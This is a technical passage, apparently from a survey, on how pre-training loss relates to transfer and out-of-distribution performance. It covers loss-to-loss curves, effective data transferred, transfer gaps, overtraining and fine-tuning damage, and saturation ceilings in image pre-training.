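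Even a clean single curve can be weak evidence that in-distribution loss determines out-of-distribution loss. If a developer always increases data in proportion to model size, both losses depend only on model size, and the points form a curve whether or not the ratios agree. A proper test needs models that reach the same in-distribution loss with different combinations of model size and data.

### What moves the curve

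In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) analysed over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so a large model early in training could have the same in-distribution (ID) loss as a small one near the end. They trained Llama, a Transformer, and Mamba, which updates a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with earlier ones, and added published models from other developers. Then they changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the same loss-to-loss curve.

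Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, shifted it slightly. The curve did not visibly change with the number or width of layers, the length of text a model reads at once, the learning rate or its schedule, or the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The tokenizer had only a minor effect on losses in bits per byte.

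Their comparison of models with about 420 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens gives an idea of the sizes involved. The last three columns are losses on the right answers:

| Pre-training corpus | Design | Loss on own corpus | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
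| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 (web pages) | Mamba | 3.17 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 (web pages) | Llama | 3.17 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

Switching the training corpus from the Pile to FineWeb-Edu cuts loss on MMLU by more than 2, while switching the model design changes it by at most 0.29. The two designs still differ by 0.46 on ARC-Easy when trained on FineWeb-Edu, even though their in-distribution (ID) losses are the same. Models trained on the Pile have lower ID loss than those trained on FineWeb-Edu but do worse on all three tests, so choosing the corpus with the lower ID loss would have meant choosing the wrong one.

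Mayilvahanan and colleagues think other architectures are unlikely to change the result, but they mention two possible exceptions. Some published models that share one embedding table between input and output tokens didn't fit the curve, and other researchers had found that adding layers gradually during training changes how perplexity relates to accuracy. The forecasting model Moirai is a stronger reason for doubt. It beat a plain Transformer trained on the same data when both were tested on ID data, but that advantage didn't carry over to OOD data. The weak effect of architecture may be specific to language models, or to the few designs that language researchers commonly use.

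Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, base a research method on the idea that capability depends only on loss when the corpus is fixed. If so, researchers can choose between model designs by their loss and test capability later. They checked this with two Transformer variants, one that normalises the network's internal values before each layer's main computation and one that does so after. On several easy tasks, accuracy followed the same trend against pre-training loss for both variants. They warn that the method can't compare corpora, because the relation between loss and capability doesn't hold when the data changes.

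In the same experiments, Lourie and colleagues repeatedly fitted a scaling law to different samples of runs with 4 million to 34 million parameters, and the estimated floor varied widely. When they let each Transformer variant have its own floor, the one that normalises afterwards appeared to overtake the other at sizes beyond those they had tested. With a shared floor, the other variant stayed ahead. A loss-to-loss law contains two floors, and both are subject to this uncertainty.

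Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, also found a single curve when they varied how models used a corpus. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of Dolma-3, a large text collection. Some models saw each document once, some saw the documents up to 64 times, and others also saw paraphrases written by a language model. Average performance on two groups of benchmarks followed one curve across all these models when plotted against loss on held-out Dolma-3 documents.

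This is a little surprising, since the paraphrases turned ordinary documents into questions, tables and FAQs, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw a shift from deduplication alone. Perhaps rewriting a document changes its style more than the knowledge a model can get from it. Averaging over benchmarks may also have hidden small shifts, and the result covers one source of documents. Among Ivanov's open models, newer ones scored higher at the same loss. These models came from developers with different corpora, so changes in data may account for part of that improvement.

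Even a single curve may not have a simple shape. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance relates to pre-training loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Task performance often means accuracy, which is harder to predict than the loss on the correct answer.

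### Effective data transferred

The laws so far describe models that receive no further training. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much data from a new distribution pre-training replaces when the model is later fine-tuned on it. They trained some Transformers only on Python code and pre-trained others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated how much additional Python data a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred.

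In one case, a model with 40 million parameters had 300,000 characters of Python for fine-tuning, and pre-training was worth about 1,000 times as much again. When fine-tuning data was scarce, the results followed

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,a}\,N^{\,b}$$

where D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the fine-tuning data, both in characters. For transfer from English, a was 0.18 and b was 0.38. Ten times the parameters therefore increases the effective data 2.4 times, about the same as 100 times the fine-tuning data would.

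Hernandez and colleagues interpret *a* as a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. When they replaced half of the English pre-training data with code in other programming languages, *a* fell to 0.096 and *k* rose elevenfold, while *b* stayed at 0.38. A smaller *a* means that the benefit of pre-training depends less on how much Python the model later sees. The measure is directional, so transfer from English to Python can differ from transfer from Python to English.

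The law also explains why pre-training changes the benefit of model size. On a small, fixed Python dataset, models trained from scratch soon became limited by data and stopped improving with size, while pre-trained models kept improving because the same pre-training provides more effective data to a larger model.

When small models had far more Python than they needed, the pre-trained ones ended up with a higher loss than models of the same size trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare pre-training to a bad starting point that the model struggles to recover from. They had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, so better settings might have avoided the problem. The law is also based on a single target, Python, and has no term for the amount of pre-training data.

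### The transfer gap

Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, supplied that missing term. They pre-trained image networks on computer-generated scenes, which come with correct labels at no extra cost, and fine-tuned them on small sets of real photographs. With p for the amount of pre-training data and f for the amount of fine-tuning data, their law has the form

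$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

G is the transfer gap, the term in the brackets that remains however much pre-training data there is. The exact version of the formula uses f + 1 in place of f, so a model with unlimited pre-training and no fine-tuning has a loss of G + E, which is the transfer floor. E is the floor for direct training, so G is the difference between the two floors. In the "bank" example, G is 0.74 bits. Fine-tuning multiplies the gap by a factor that shrinks as fine-tuning data increases, and with enough data the gap disappears.

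A developer whose results have levelled off can use the law to decide whether to generate more synthetic images or change them. If G is small and α is low, more images will help, although it may take very many. If G is large, the developer has to change the images. Mikami and colleagues found that more objects per scene and more varied lighting and backgrounds reduced the gap, while adding surface textures to the objects increased it. They suspect that textures let a network recognise the synthetic objects without learning their shapes. The gap also shrank roughly as a power law in network size, whereas the transfer floor in the loss-to-loss law is a constant that the curve approaches as models grow.

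*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) applied the same law to language. Barnett fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 15 points in its pre-training on the Pile, using small samples of five datasets. The fitted gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented universe. The pre-training exponent varied much less, from 0.61 to 0.76.

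Given those constants, the benefit of more pre-training or fine-tuning data differs by dataset. At the last checkpoint, the pre-training term for the invented biographies is about 0.05, compared with a gap of 2.57, so unlimited further pre-training on the Pile would remove only 2% of the excess loss. Ten times the fine-tuning data would remove about a quarter. For the mathematics papers, unlimited pre-training would remove roughly a fifth, and ten times the fine-tuning data would remove about an eighth.

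The gap is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a dataset is. It was only 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, although DNA has little in common with English. Barnett argues that the genome has little structure to learn, as its high floor of 2.68 suggests, so even pre-training on relevant data would not have helped much. It is harder to explain why the gap was 0.60 for emails from the company Enron, which are in the Pile, but smaller for mathematics papers written after the Pile was assembled. Barnett tested only one model size and used small fine-tuning sets, so the ranking of the gaps may not hold for larger models.

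### Pre-training data and the best model size

Physicists have since found that pre-training data can also change how a fine-tuned model's loss depends on size and data. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues trained networks to sort simulated jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into ten types according to the particle that started them. They pre-trained the networks with labels on one of four selections of other simulated jets, keeping the number of jets the same, and then fine-tuned them. They used 12 network sizes, from about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters.

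In experiments on classifying particle jets, the best way to divide a growing compute budget between a larger network and more fine-tuning data depended on the pre-training data. Without pre-training, the best amount of fine-tuning data grew as compute to the power 0.48. Pre-training on ordinary quark and gluon jets left this exponent almost unchanged at 0.47. Adding jets from the decays of hypothetical heavy particles, which have several prongs like most of the ten target types, raised it to 0.78. After pre-training on this mixture, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 6 times the fine-tuning data and 1.7 times the parameters, instead of about 3 times each.

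These exponents describe how to divide compute between model size and data, but they are related to α and β, the exponents for the fall in loss. In the additive law, minimising the loss at a fixed N × D makes the ratio of the data exponent to the size exponent equal to α/β. That ratio rose from about 0.9 without pre-training to 3.5 with the full mixture. A loss-to-loss law like Brandfonbrener and colleagues' would have left it unchanged, because it multiplies α and β by the same κ. The ratio was nearly the same across their six corpora, but they trained each model from scratch and didn't fine-tune it. A developer who fine-tunes therefore can't assume that the best model size is independent of the pre-training data.

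The large shift is fairly certain, since a second way of estimating the exponents gave 0.75 for the full mixture. The small effect of ordinary jets is less certain, because the second method gave 0.58 instead of 0.47, although it fitted the data poorly. The cause of the shift is unclear because the added jets simultaneously made the pre-training data more varied, made it more similar to the final task, and raised the number of label categories from 17 to 188.

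## Cases where a falling pre-training loss misleads about transfer

The clean loss-to-loss curves came mostly from experiments that kept the corpus fixed, tested models without further training, and measured loss rather than accuracy. Outside those conditions, pre-training loss can fall while results on other data stall or get worse. Sometimes the training data lacks what the target requires, fine-tuning damages features the network had already learned, or the test measures progress poorly. Two networks with the same loss may also have learned different features.

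### Targets outside the training data

The clearest failures come from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a crystal's formation energy, the change in energy when its elements combine. The models learned from labelled examples, without pre-training. For each test, they removed one group of materials, such as everything containing hydrogen, and trained a model on most of the others. They measured ID error on the others left out of training and OOD error on the removed group. They ran more than 700 tests across three databases.

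Most of the tests were easy. On one database, a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as a set of linked atoms, explained over 95% of the variance in energy for 85% of the left-out elements. Even boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so for 68%. The serious failures were mainly on nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

More training data often worsened predictions for those elements. When the training set without hydrogen grew from 10,000 to a million structures, the graph network's error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, while its ID error kept falling. Its predictions for fluorine compounds also worsened when the training set without fluorine grew from 100 to 100,000 structures. Longer training had a similar effect. The boosted trees' error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while their ID error was still falling.

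The growing bias did not show in the ID curve. When the network was trained on only 1% of the data, its errors on hydrogen compounds were centred near zero. With more data they shifted towards overestimates, probably because the network had learned more firmly a relation between chemistry and energy that doesn't hold for hydrogen. The "bank" example shows how learning more from the training data can make OOD predictions worse. A model that gives "account" and "holiday" equal probability starts with a loss of 1 bit on the new text, and learning the pre-training text raises it to 1.74 bits. Here OOD loss rises towards the transfer floor from below, which can't happen under the loss-to-loss law if K is positive.

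Although the predictions were bad, they still correlated with the true energies, at 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds, so a simple correction might remove much of the error.

To find out what made a test hard, Li, Rubungo and colleagues mapped the models' internal representations and checked whether the test materials lay in regions that the training materials covered well. When they left magnesium out of training, 76% of the test materials lay in those regions. When they left out oxygen, only 13% did, and the network explained almost none of the variance among the rest. Other researchers had presented a test on structures with five or more elements as evidence of an emergent ability, but 92% of its materials lay in well-covered regions, and error on it fell with more data in the usual way. Coverage is better for identifying hard groups of materials than hard individual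 ones, because it only loosely tracks the error on each material.

*Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) is more pessimistic and describes all current approaches as collapsing beyond their training distribution. Its tests include formation energies far outside the training range, so the disagreement may partly be about what counts as a new material.

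### Equal loss, different features

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is the standard demonstration that networks with equal pre-training losses can transfer differently. The researchers generated artificial text from known probability rules, such as a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained networks to fill in masked words until the loss had almost reached that minimum, then tested them on new tasks, such as identifying a grammatical category in a sentence.

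In three comparisons, networks with nearly the same pre-training loss differed in accuracy on the new tasks. Accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had levelled off. Larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones. Networks trained with an extra objective designed to make transfer worse were less accurate than normally trained ones.

A look-up table that stores the correct probabilities for every masked word would have the lowest possible pre-training loss, yet a linear probe on those probabilities did worse than a probe on a trained network's features. Many sets of features can lead to the same probabilities, and therefore the same loss, but transfer depends on which features the network uses.

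Among networks with the same pre-training loss, flatter ones transferred better. A network is flat if its loss rises little when its parameters change slightly. Liu and colleagues also proved that ordinary training on small random batches favours flat solutions among those with the minimum loss, which would explain why continuing to train after reaching the minimum still helped. The effect may be weaker in practice, since they couldn't reach the minimum loss on large collections of real text.

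*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) does provide some evidence from real text. It compares two language models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found no visible effect of depth or width, but 256 layers is unusually deep, and the downstream difference was small.

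### Fine-tuning after long pre-training

Longer pre-training can also leave a network more easily damaged by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pre-training. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on school science questions. Overall, it matched a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

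This effect, called catastrophic overtraining, did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so larger models might show the effect only after training on more tokens.

The proposed cause is "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the same change to the parameters does more harm after longer pre-training. To test this, the researchers trained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text and added random noise to their parameters. The noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. As pre-training continued, the perplexity of the noisy models fell while the benefit of extra training exceeded this growing harm, then rose once the harm became larger. With more noise, the rise began earlier in pre-training.

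Their mathematical account uses a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But it also gives the noise something new to damage, which costs at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width and γ sets the size of the noise. Further training therefore does net harm once

$$\sigma < 2d\gamma^2$$

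Suppose the right-hand side is 0.1. A feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and carries a penalty of about 0.05, so it is well worth learning. A feature of strength 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.0025, but its penalty is about 0.005, which is larger than the reduction. Pre-training loss falls in both cases because it doesn't include the penalty.

Fine-tuning small models produced the same pattern as random noise. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, reduced the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task. Even with the learning rate that worked best for the new task, long pre-training eventually worsened perplexity on the original web text for four of six fine-tuning datasets. For two of the six, it also worsened perplexity on the new task.

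In a follow-up, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the damage from fine-tuning to the learning rate during pre-training. They found that lowering the rate towards the end of a run, as developers usually do, makes models "sharper", the opposite of flat. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant before lowering it, the damage surged just when the rate began to fall. If this explanation is right, the number of training tokens matters less than how the learning rate changes at the end of the run.

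The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all of their small models, and the longer-trained ones were still more sensitive. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of training length and learning rate are hard to separate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking the learning rate to sharpness is correlational.

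Liu and colleagues' networks transferred better with longer training, but the improvement came after the loss had reached its minimum. Springer and colleagues point out that language models trained on web text rarely get that far, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the results above.

The damage also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) switched gradually from the pre-training loss to the instruction-tuning loss. Their best result on one instruction dataset came from the last checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained. Mixing some pre-training examples into the fine-tuning data also reduced the damage. An overtrained model may therefore still contain what it learned, and abrupt fine-tuning may be what destroys it.

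Repeating the pre-training data is a separate risk. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model after each of four passes through its pre-training data. The version from the first pass did best and the one from the fourth did worst, though the last three differed very little from one another. The paper concludes that repeating data could easily lead to overfitting.

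### Robustness that disappears during fine-tuning

In image recognition, fine-tuning can remove an advantage on unfamiliar data even while accuracy on that data rises. Accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on outside test sets well for most image networks. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied exceptions to this trend using "effective robustness":

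$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{out}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

Here acc_in is accuracy on ImageNet, acc_out is accuracy on an outside test set, and β is the outside accuracy that the trend predicts. For ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet, the fitted trend predicts about 63% for a network that scores 75% on ImageNet. If that network scored 66% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness would be three percentage points.

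When networks pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images, were fine-tuned on ImageNet, their effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then declined. Larger networks and larger, more varied pre-training datasets gave higher peaks. By the end of fine-tuning, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, two other out-of-distribution test sets. Networks trained from scratch on ImageNet never had significant effective robustness.

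When its lead over the trend peaked during fine-tuning, the best pre-trained network correctly classified 10% of the images that every ordinary network in the comparison got wrong. So pre-training had given it abilities that ImageNet accuracy didn't reveal. Further fine-tuning reduced this lead but raised the network's accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

Simple forgetting doesn't seem to explain the loss of effective robustness. Fine-tuning an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network still lost its effective robustness. Freezing the features isn't a reliable remedy either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of adapting image networks and reports the lowest OOD robustness for linear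 probes, which freeze the features (61%), and the highest for full fine-tuning (73%).

### When loss and task scores disagree

Even loss on the target task can mislead if users care about a different score. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in various languages and fine-tuned checkpoints for translation. They measured both cross-entropy on the translations and BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference.

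When the pre-training text was half English and half the target language, both measures improved steadily with more of it. BLEU followed a law of the form

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\log(A\,D^{\alpha})\right)^{\beta}$$

where D is the amount of pre-training data and A, α and β are fitted constants. (This α and β are not the exponents of the additive law.) English-to-French translation behaved differently when the model had pre-trained only on English and had relatively little translation data for fine-tuning. Beyond a certain amount of pre-training, BLEU fluctuated or fell, while cross-entropy on the translations kept improving. A developer who looked only at the loss would have kept adding English text.

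The lack of French in the pre-training data seems to matter, since pre-training on French alone caused no such break, while pre-training on German alone or Romanian alone did. But a language mismatch isn't sufficient to cause a break. English-to-German translation improved smoothly even after pre-training on only French or only Romanian. Isik and colleagues don't explain why the two language pairs differ.

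COMET, another translation score, showed the same break, so it isn't just a quirk of BLEU. One possible reason is that cross-entropy is measured on each word given the correct previous words, whereas a model translating text has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. With the full translation dataset of 21 billion tokens, pre-training made little difference to either measure.

Irregular trends are common on other tasks too. Of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined, only 18 (39%) fit a linear trend, with performance improving predictably as pre-training loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

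Some of this irregularity comes from the way researchers run the tests. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave an erratic curve in one study, which used fewer answer choices, and a clean curve in another. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one reading test, measuring loss on program code instead of web pages reversed which of two pre-training corpora looked better.

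A reply from Apple is more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out loss altogether and predicted accuracy Q from training compute C:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The researchers fitted the constants separately for each of 12 benchmarks and kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20. The average error was 2 percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. This doesn't really refute the 39% figure, because they chose popular benchmarks and trained one kind of Transformer on only two mixtures of data. They also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit, which removes the region where sudden jumps are hardest to predict.

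van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, worked on exactly that region. Small models score near zero on hard mathematics problems, so their scores show no trend. The researchers made the problems easier by degrees, for example by revealing part of a worked solution, and fitted accuracy as a joint function of model scale and the amount of help. They then set the help to zero to predict how a large model would do on the original test.

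In one series of models, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems stayed near zero until training compute reached 10²² operations. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. The small models had been improving, but the original test was too hard to show it. Across several families of models and three tests, such hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The main comparisons exclude cases where every model already scored above zero, so they favour the cases where hints should help most.

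Hints don't make every forecast accurate, because some curves really do level off or turn down. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network, instead of fitting a fixed formula, to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens, which an average would hide. The network's mean error on 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-shaped curve.

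### What a fixed corpus guarantees

With a fixed corpus and no fine-tuning, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a regularity that contrasts with these failures. Lourie and colleagues later named it the "perplexity-capability correspondence".

Weight decay did not visibly shift Mayilvahanan and colleagues' loss-to-loss curves, but it can affect how well a model performs after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) also varied weight decay, then fine-tuned their models on reasoning and other tasks. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both models did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

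The model with the highest of those losses gave the correct token about 9% less probability, on geometric average, than the model with the lowest. Developers who choose settings by loss would normally reject it. Han and colleagues also found that linear probes did better on models with stronger weight decay, so part of the advantage was probably present in the features before fine-tuning. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and warn that a lower loss may matter more in much larger or longer runs.

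In the materials results, OOD error rose even though the training data was fixed, the models weren't fine-tuned and the error measure was simple. A fixed corpus may put models on a common curve, but it doesn't guarantee that the curve goes down. For language models it usually does, perhaps because a large collection of web text covers at least part of most test texts. The curve is less likely to go down when the target lies outside the training data.

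Developers who plan to fine-tune a model can check during pre-training whether transfer is improving. Isik and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a checkpoint at regular intervals and recording the score that users care about. Three checkpoints are enough for a first fit of their scaling law. If the scores rise and fall instead of following the law, the developer should compare the best checkpoint with a model trained only on the target task, to see whether the pre-training data is helping.

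## Where supervised pre-training on images stops improving transfer

Image researchers long judged networks by their accuracy on ImageNet, assuming that a better ImageNet classifier would also be more useful for other tasks. This assumption held up well in its first systematic test, but less well when researchers studied much larger networks and labelled datasets, and tasks that had little in common with the pre-training labels.

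### Better ImageNet classifiers usually transferred better

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, 2018) trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet with the same settings, then tested them on 12 other labelled image datasets, including ones of food, pets, cars and textures. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%.

A gain of one percentage point means more on a task where networks already score 98% than on one where they score 50%. The researchers therefore converted each accuracy p to its log odds, or logit:

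$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Equal steps on the log-odds scale multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, but from 98% only to 98.7%. On this scale, average accuracy on the 12 datasets rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99 for linear probes and 0.96 after full fine-tuning.

For linear probes, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy depended on training every network the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used networks that other developers had published, the correlation was low and no longer statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including dropout, which switches off random units during training, and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the label. These choices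 changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, but together they changed transfer accuracy about as much as swapping the best of the 16 networks for the worst. They had much less effect on transfer accuracy after fine-tuning.

A better network design could also improve results on a new task where pre-training on ImageNet hardly helped. The best network for recognising car models scored 92.7% when trained on that task from scratch and 93.3% when pre-trained on ImageNet first. For aircraft, the scores were 88.8% and 89.0%.

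Many standard test collections, including ImageNet, consist of pictures that people had posted on the web for other reasons. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer* (2023) instead uses six collections gathered for practical purposes, such as diagnosing leaf diseases, detecting melanoma and identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. On four of the six, network designs newer than VGG (2014) brought little or no improvement. An extra percentage point on ImageNet went with a gain of less than 0.05 points on the new task.

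### A ceiling in 4,800 training runs

In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) examined a far wider range of networks, with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. They gathered more than 4,800 runs from other projects. Most of the networks were Vision Transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes words, or MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor the Transformer's attention mechanism. Another 249 were ResNets, a common convolutional design.

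All the networks were trained on labeled images, some from JFT, which has 303 million images in 18,000 categories, and the rest from ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in 21,000 categories. The researchers scored them on 25 new tasks, mainly by training a linear classifier on their frozen features using 1 to 25 examples per class.

They fitted the results for each task with

$$e_{DS} = k\,(e_{US})^{\alpha} + e_{IR}$$

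where e_US is the error (one minus accuracy) on the pre-training task, e_DS is the error on the new task, and k and α are fitted constants. This α is not the parameter exponent. The last term, e_IR, is the error that would remain on the new task if the network made no mistakes on the pre-training task, so the ceiling on accuracy is 1 − e_IR. The formula has the same shape as the loss-to-loss law, with errors instead of losses and e_IR in the place of the transfer floor.

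For example, if k = 0.5, α = 2 and e_IR = 0.10, raising pre-training accuracy from 10% to 30% raises accuracy on the new task from 49.5% to 65.5%. Raising pre-training accuracy from 30% to 50% adds 12 points on the new task. Going from 50% to 100% would add only 12.5 more, bringing the network to its ceiling of 90%.

For many of the real tasks, the fitted ceiling was well below 100%. Accuracy stopped improving early on classifying microscope images of colorectal tissue and on classifying land use in the UC-Merced aerial photographs. It levelled off much more slowly on ImageNet, whose categories resemble those of the pre-training data. The boundary between early and late saturation is loose, as Abnar and colleagues say in one place that gains diminish gradually on recognising car models and on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, but elsewhere list both tasks among the fast-saturating ones.

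Networks with similar pre-training accuracy often differed widely on the new tasks, and one network commonly beat another on JFT but lost to it elsewhere. The researchers therefore had to decide which points the curve should follow. An average would depend on which settings people had tried most often. For example, a thousand slight variations of a mediocre network would pull the curve down.

Abnar and colleagues used the upper edge of the convex hull instead of all the points. This edge is like a string stretched over the top of the points, and every position on it is achievable in principle. Suppose one network scores 30% on the pre-training task and 60% on the new one, and another scores 50% and 70%. Flipping a coin for each image to choose between them gives average scores of 40% and 65%. A third network that scores 40% and 62% lies below the edge, so adding copies of it doesn't change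 the edge. When Abnar and colleagues predicted the results of networks with higher pre-training accuracy, the error was about ten times smaller with the hull than with all the points. Five hundred runs were enough for a stable fit.

The hull's upper edge can be straight or flatten out but can never get steeper, so a curve fitted to it can't reveal increasing returns. But accuracy on the new tasks also flattened in controlled runs of four sizes of Vision Transformer, from 9 million to 324 million parameters, trained on between 2% and 100% of JFT for up to 21 passes through the data.

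The controlled runs also followed the same curve whether network size, amount of data or training time increased, so these quantities added little to the prediction once the researchers knew a network's pre-training accuracy. Changes to the design or the other training settings did move networks off the curve. The predictions were least accurate for diabetic eye disease, cancer in lymph nodes and a task based on street scenes filmed from a car.

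The height of a ceiling is much less certain than the flattening. Abnar and colleagues fitted their curves to networks with pre-training accuracy of up to 45% and tested them on networks between 45% and 50%, but the ceiling is the curve's value for transfer accuracy at 100% pre-training accuracy. The illustrative curve above has a ceiling of 90%. A curve with k = 0.584, α = 1.376 and no remaining error has a ceiling of 100%, yet the two stay within 1.3 percentage points of each other at every pre-training accuracy from 10% to 50%. The tasks that saturate early are better evidence, because their accuracy stopped improving within the range of networks tested.

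### Why the ceiling depends on both tasks

The ceiling depends on how the pre-training task relates to the new one, since it moved when the researchers replaced JFT with ImageNet-21K. Some tasks are impossible to do perfectly. If experts disagreed about a tenth of the tissue samples, for example, no network could match all the labels. But a ceiling with only that cause should stay in the same place whatever the network learned first.

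The ceiling also usually rose when the linear classifier had more examples of the new task. But for cat and dog breeds, the ceiling was lower with more examples after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, and almost unchanged after pre-training on JFT. Since the number of examples matters, part of a low few-shot ceiling comes from having too few labels to train the classifier, and only the rest reflects what the network failed to learn.

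Abnar and colleagues trained few-shot classifiers on the features from each layer to see where in the network the improvement stopped. For ImageNet, later layers did better, and the last did best. For colorectal tissue, features from layer 5 or 6 did better than the final ones, and the aerial photographs gave a similar result. Earlier layers tend to detect simple patterns that many kinds of image share, while later layers detect finer details that help distinguish the training categories.

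The researchers conclude that performance on a task saturates when the network lacks the fine-grained features the task requires. Scaling makes the top layers better at predicting the pre-training labels, which does little for a task that relies on lower layers. The layer results fit this explanation, but they don't show whether the network never learned the missing features or learned them in lower layers and discarded them in higher ones. Training on labels might cause the network to discard them, because it rewards treating all members of a category alike.

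The same pattern appeared after full fine-tuning on the 19 varied tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), using 1,000 training examples per task. The ceiling is therefore not limited to frozen features, although 1,000 examples is few for retraining a large network.

### Trading pre-training accuracy for transfer

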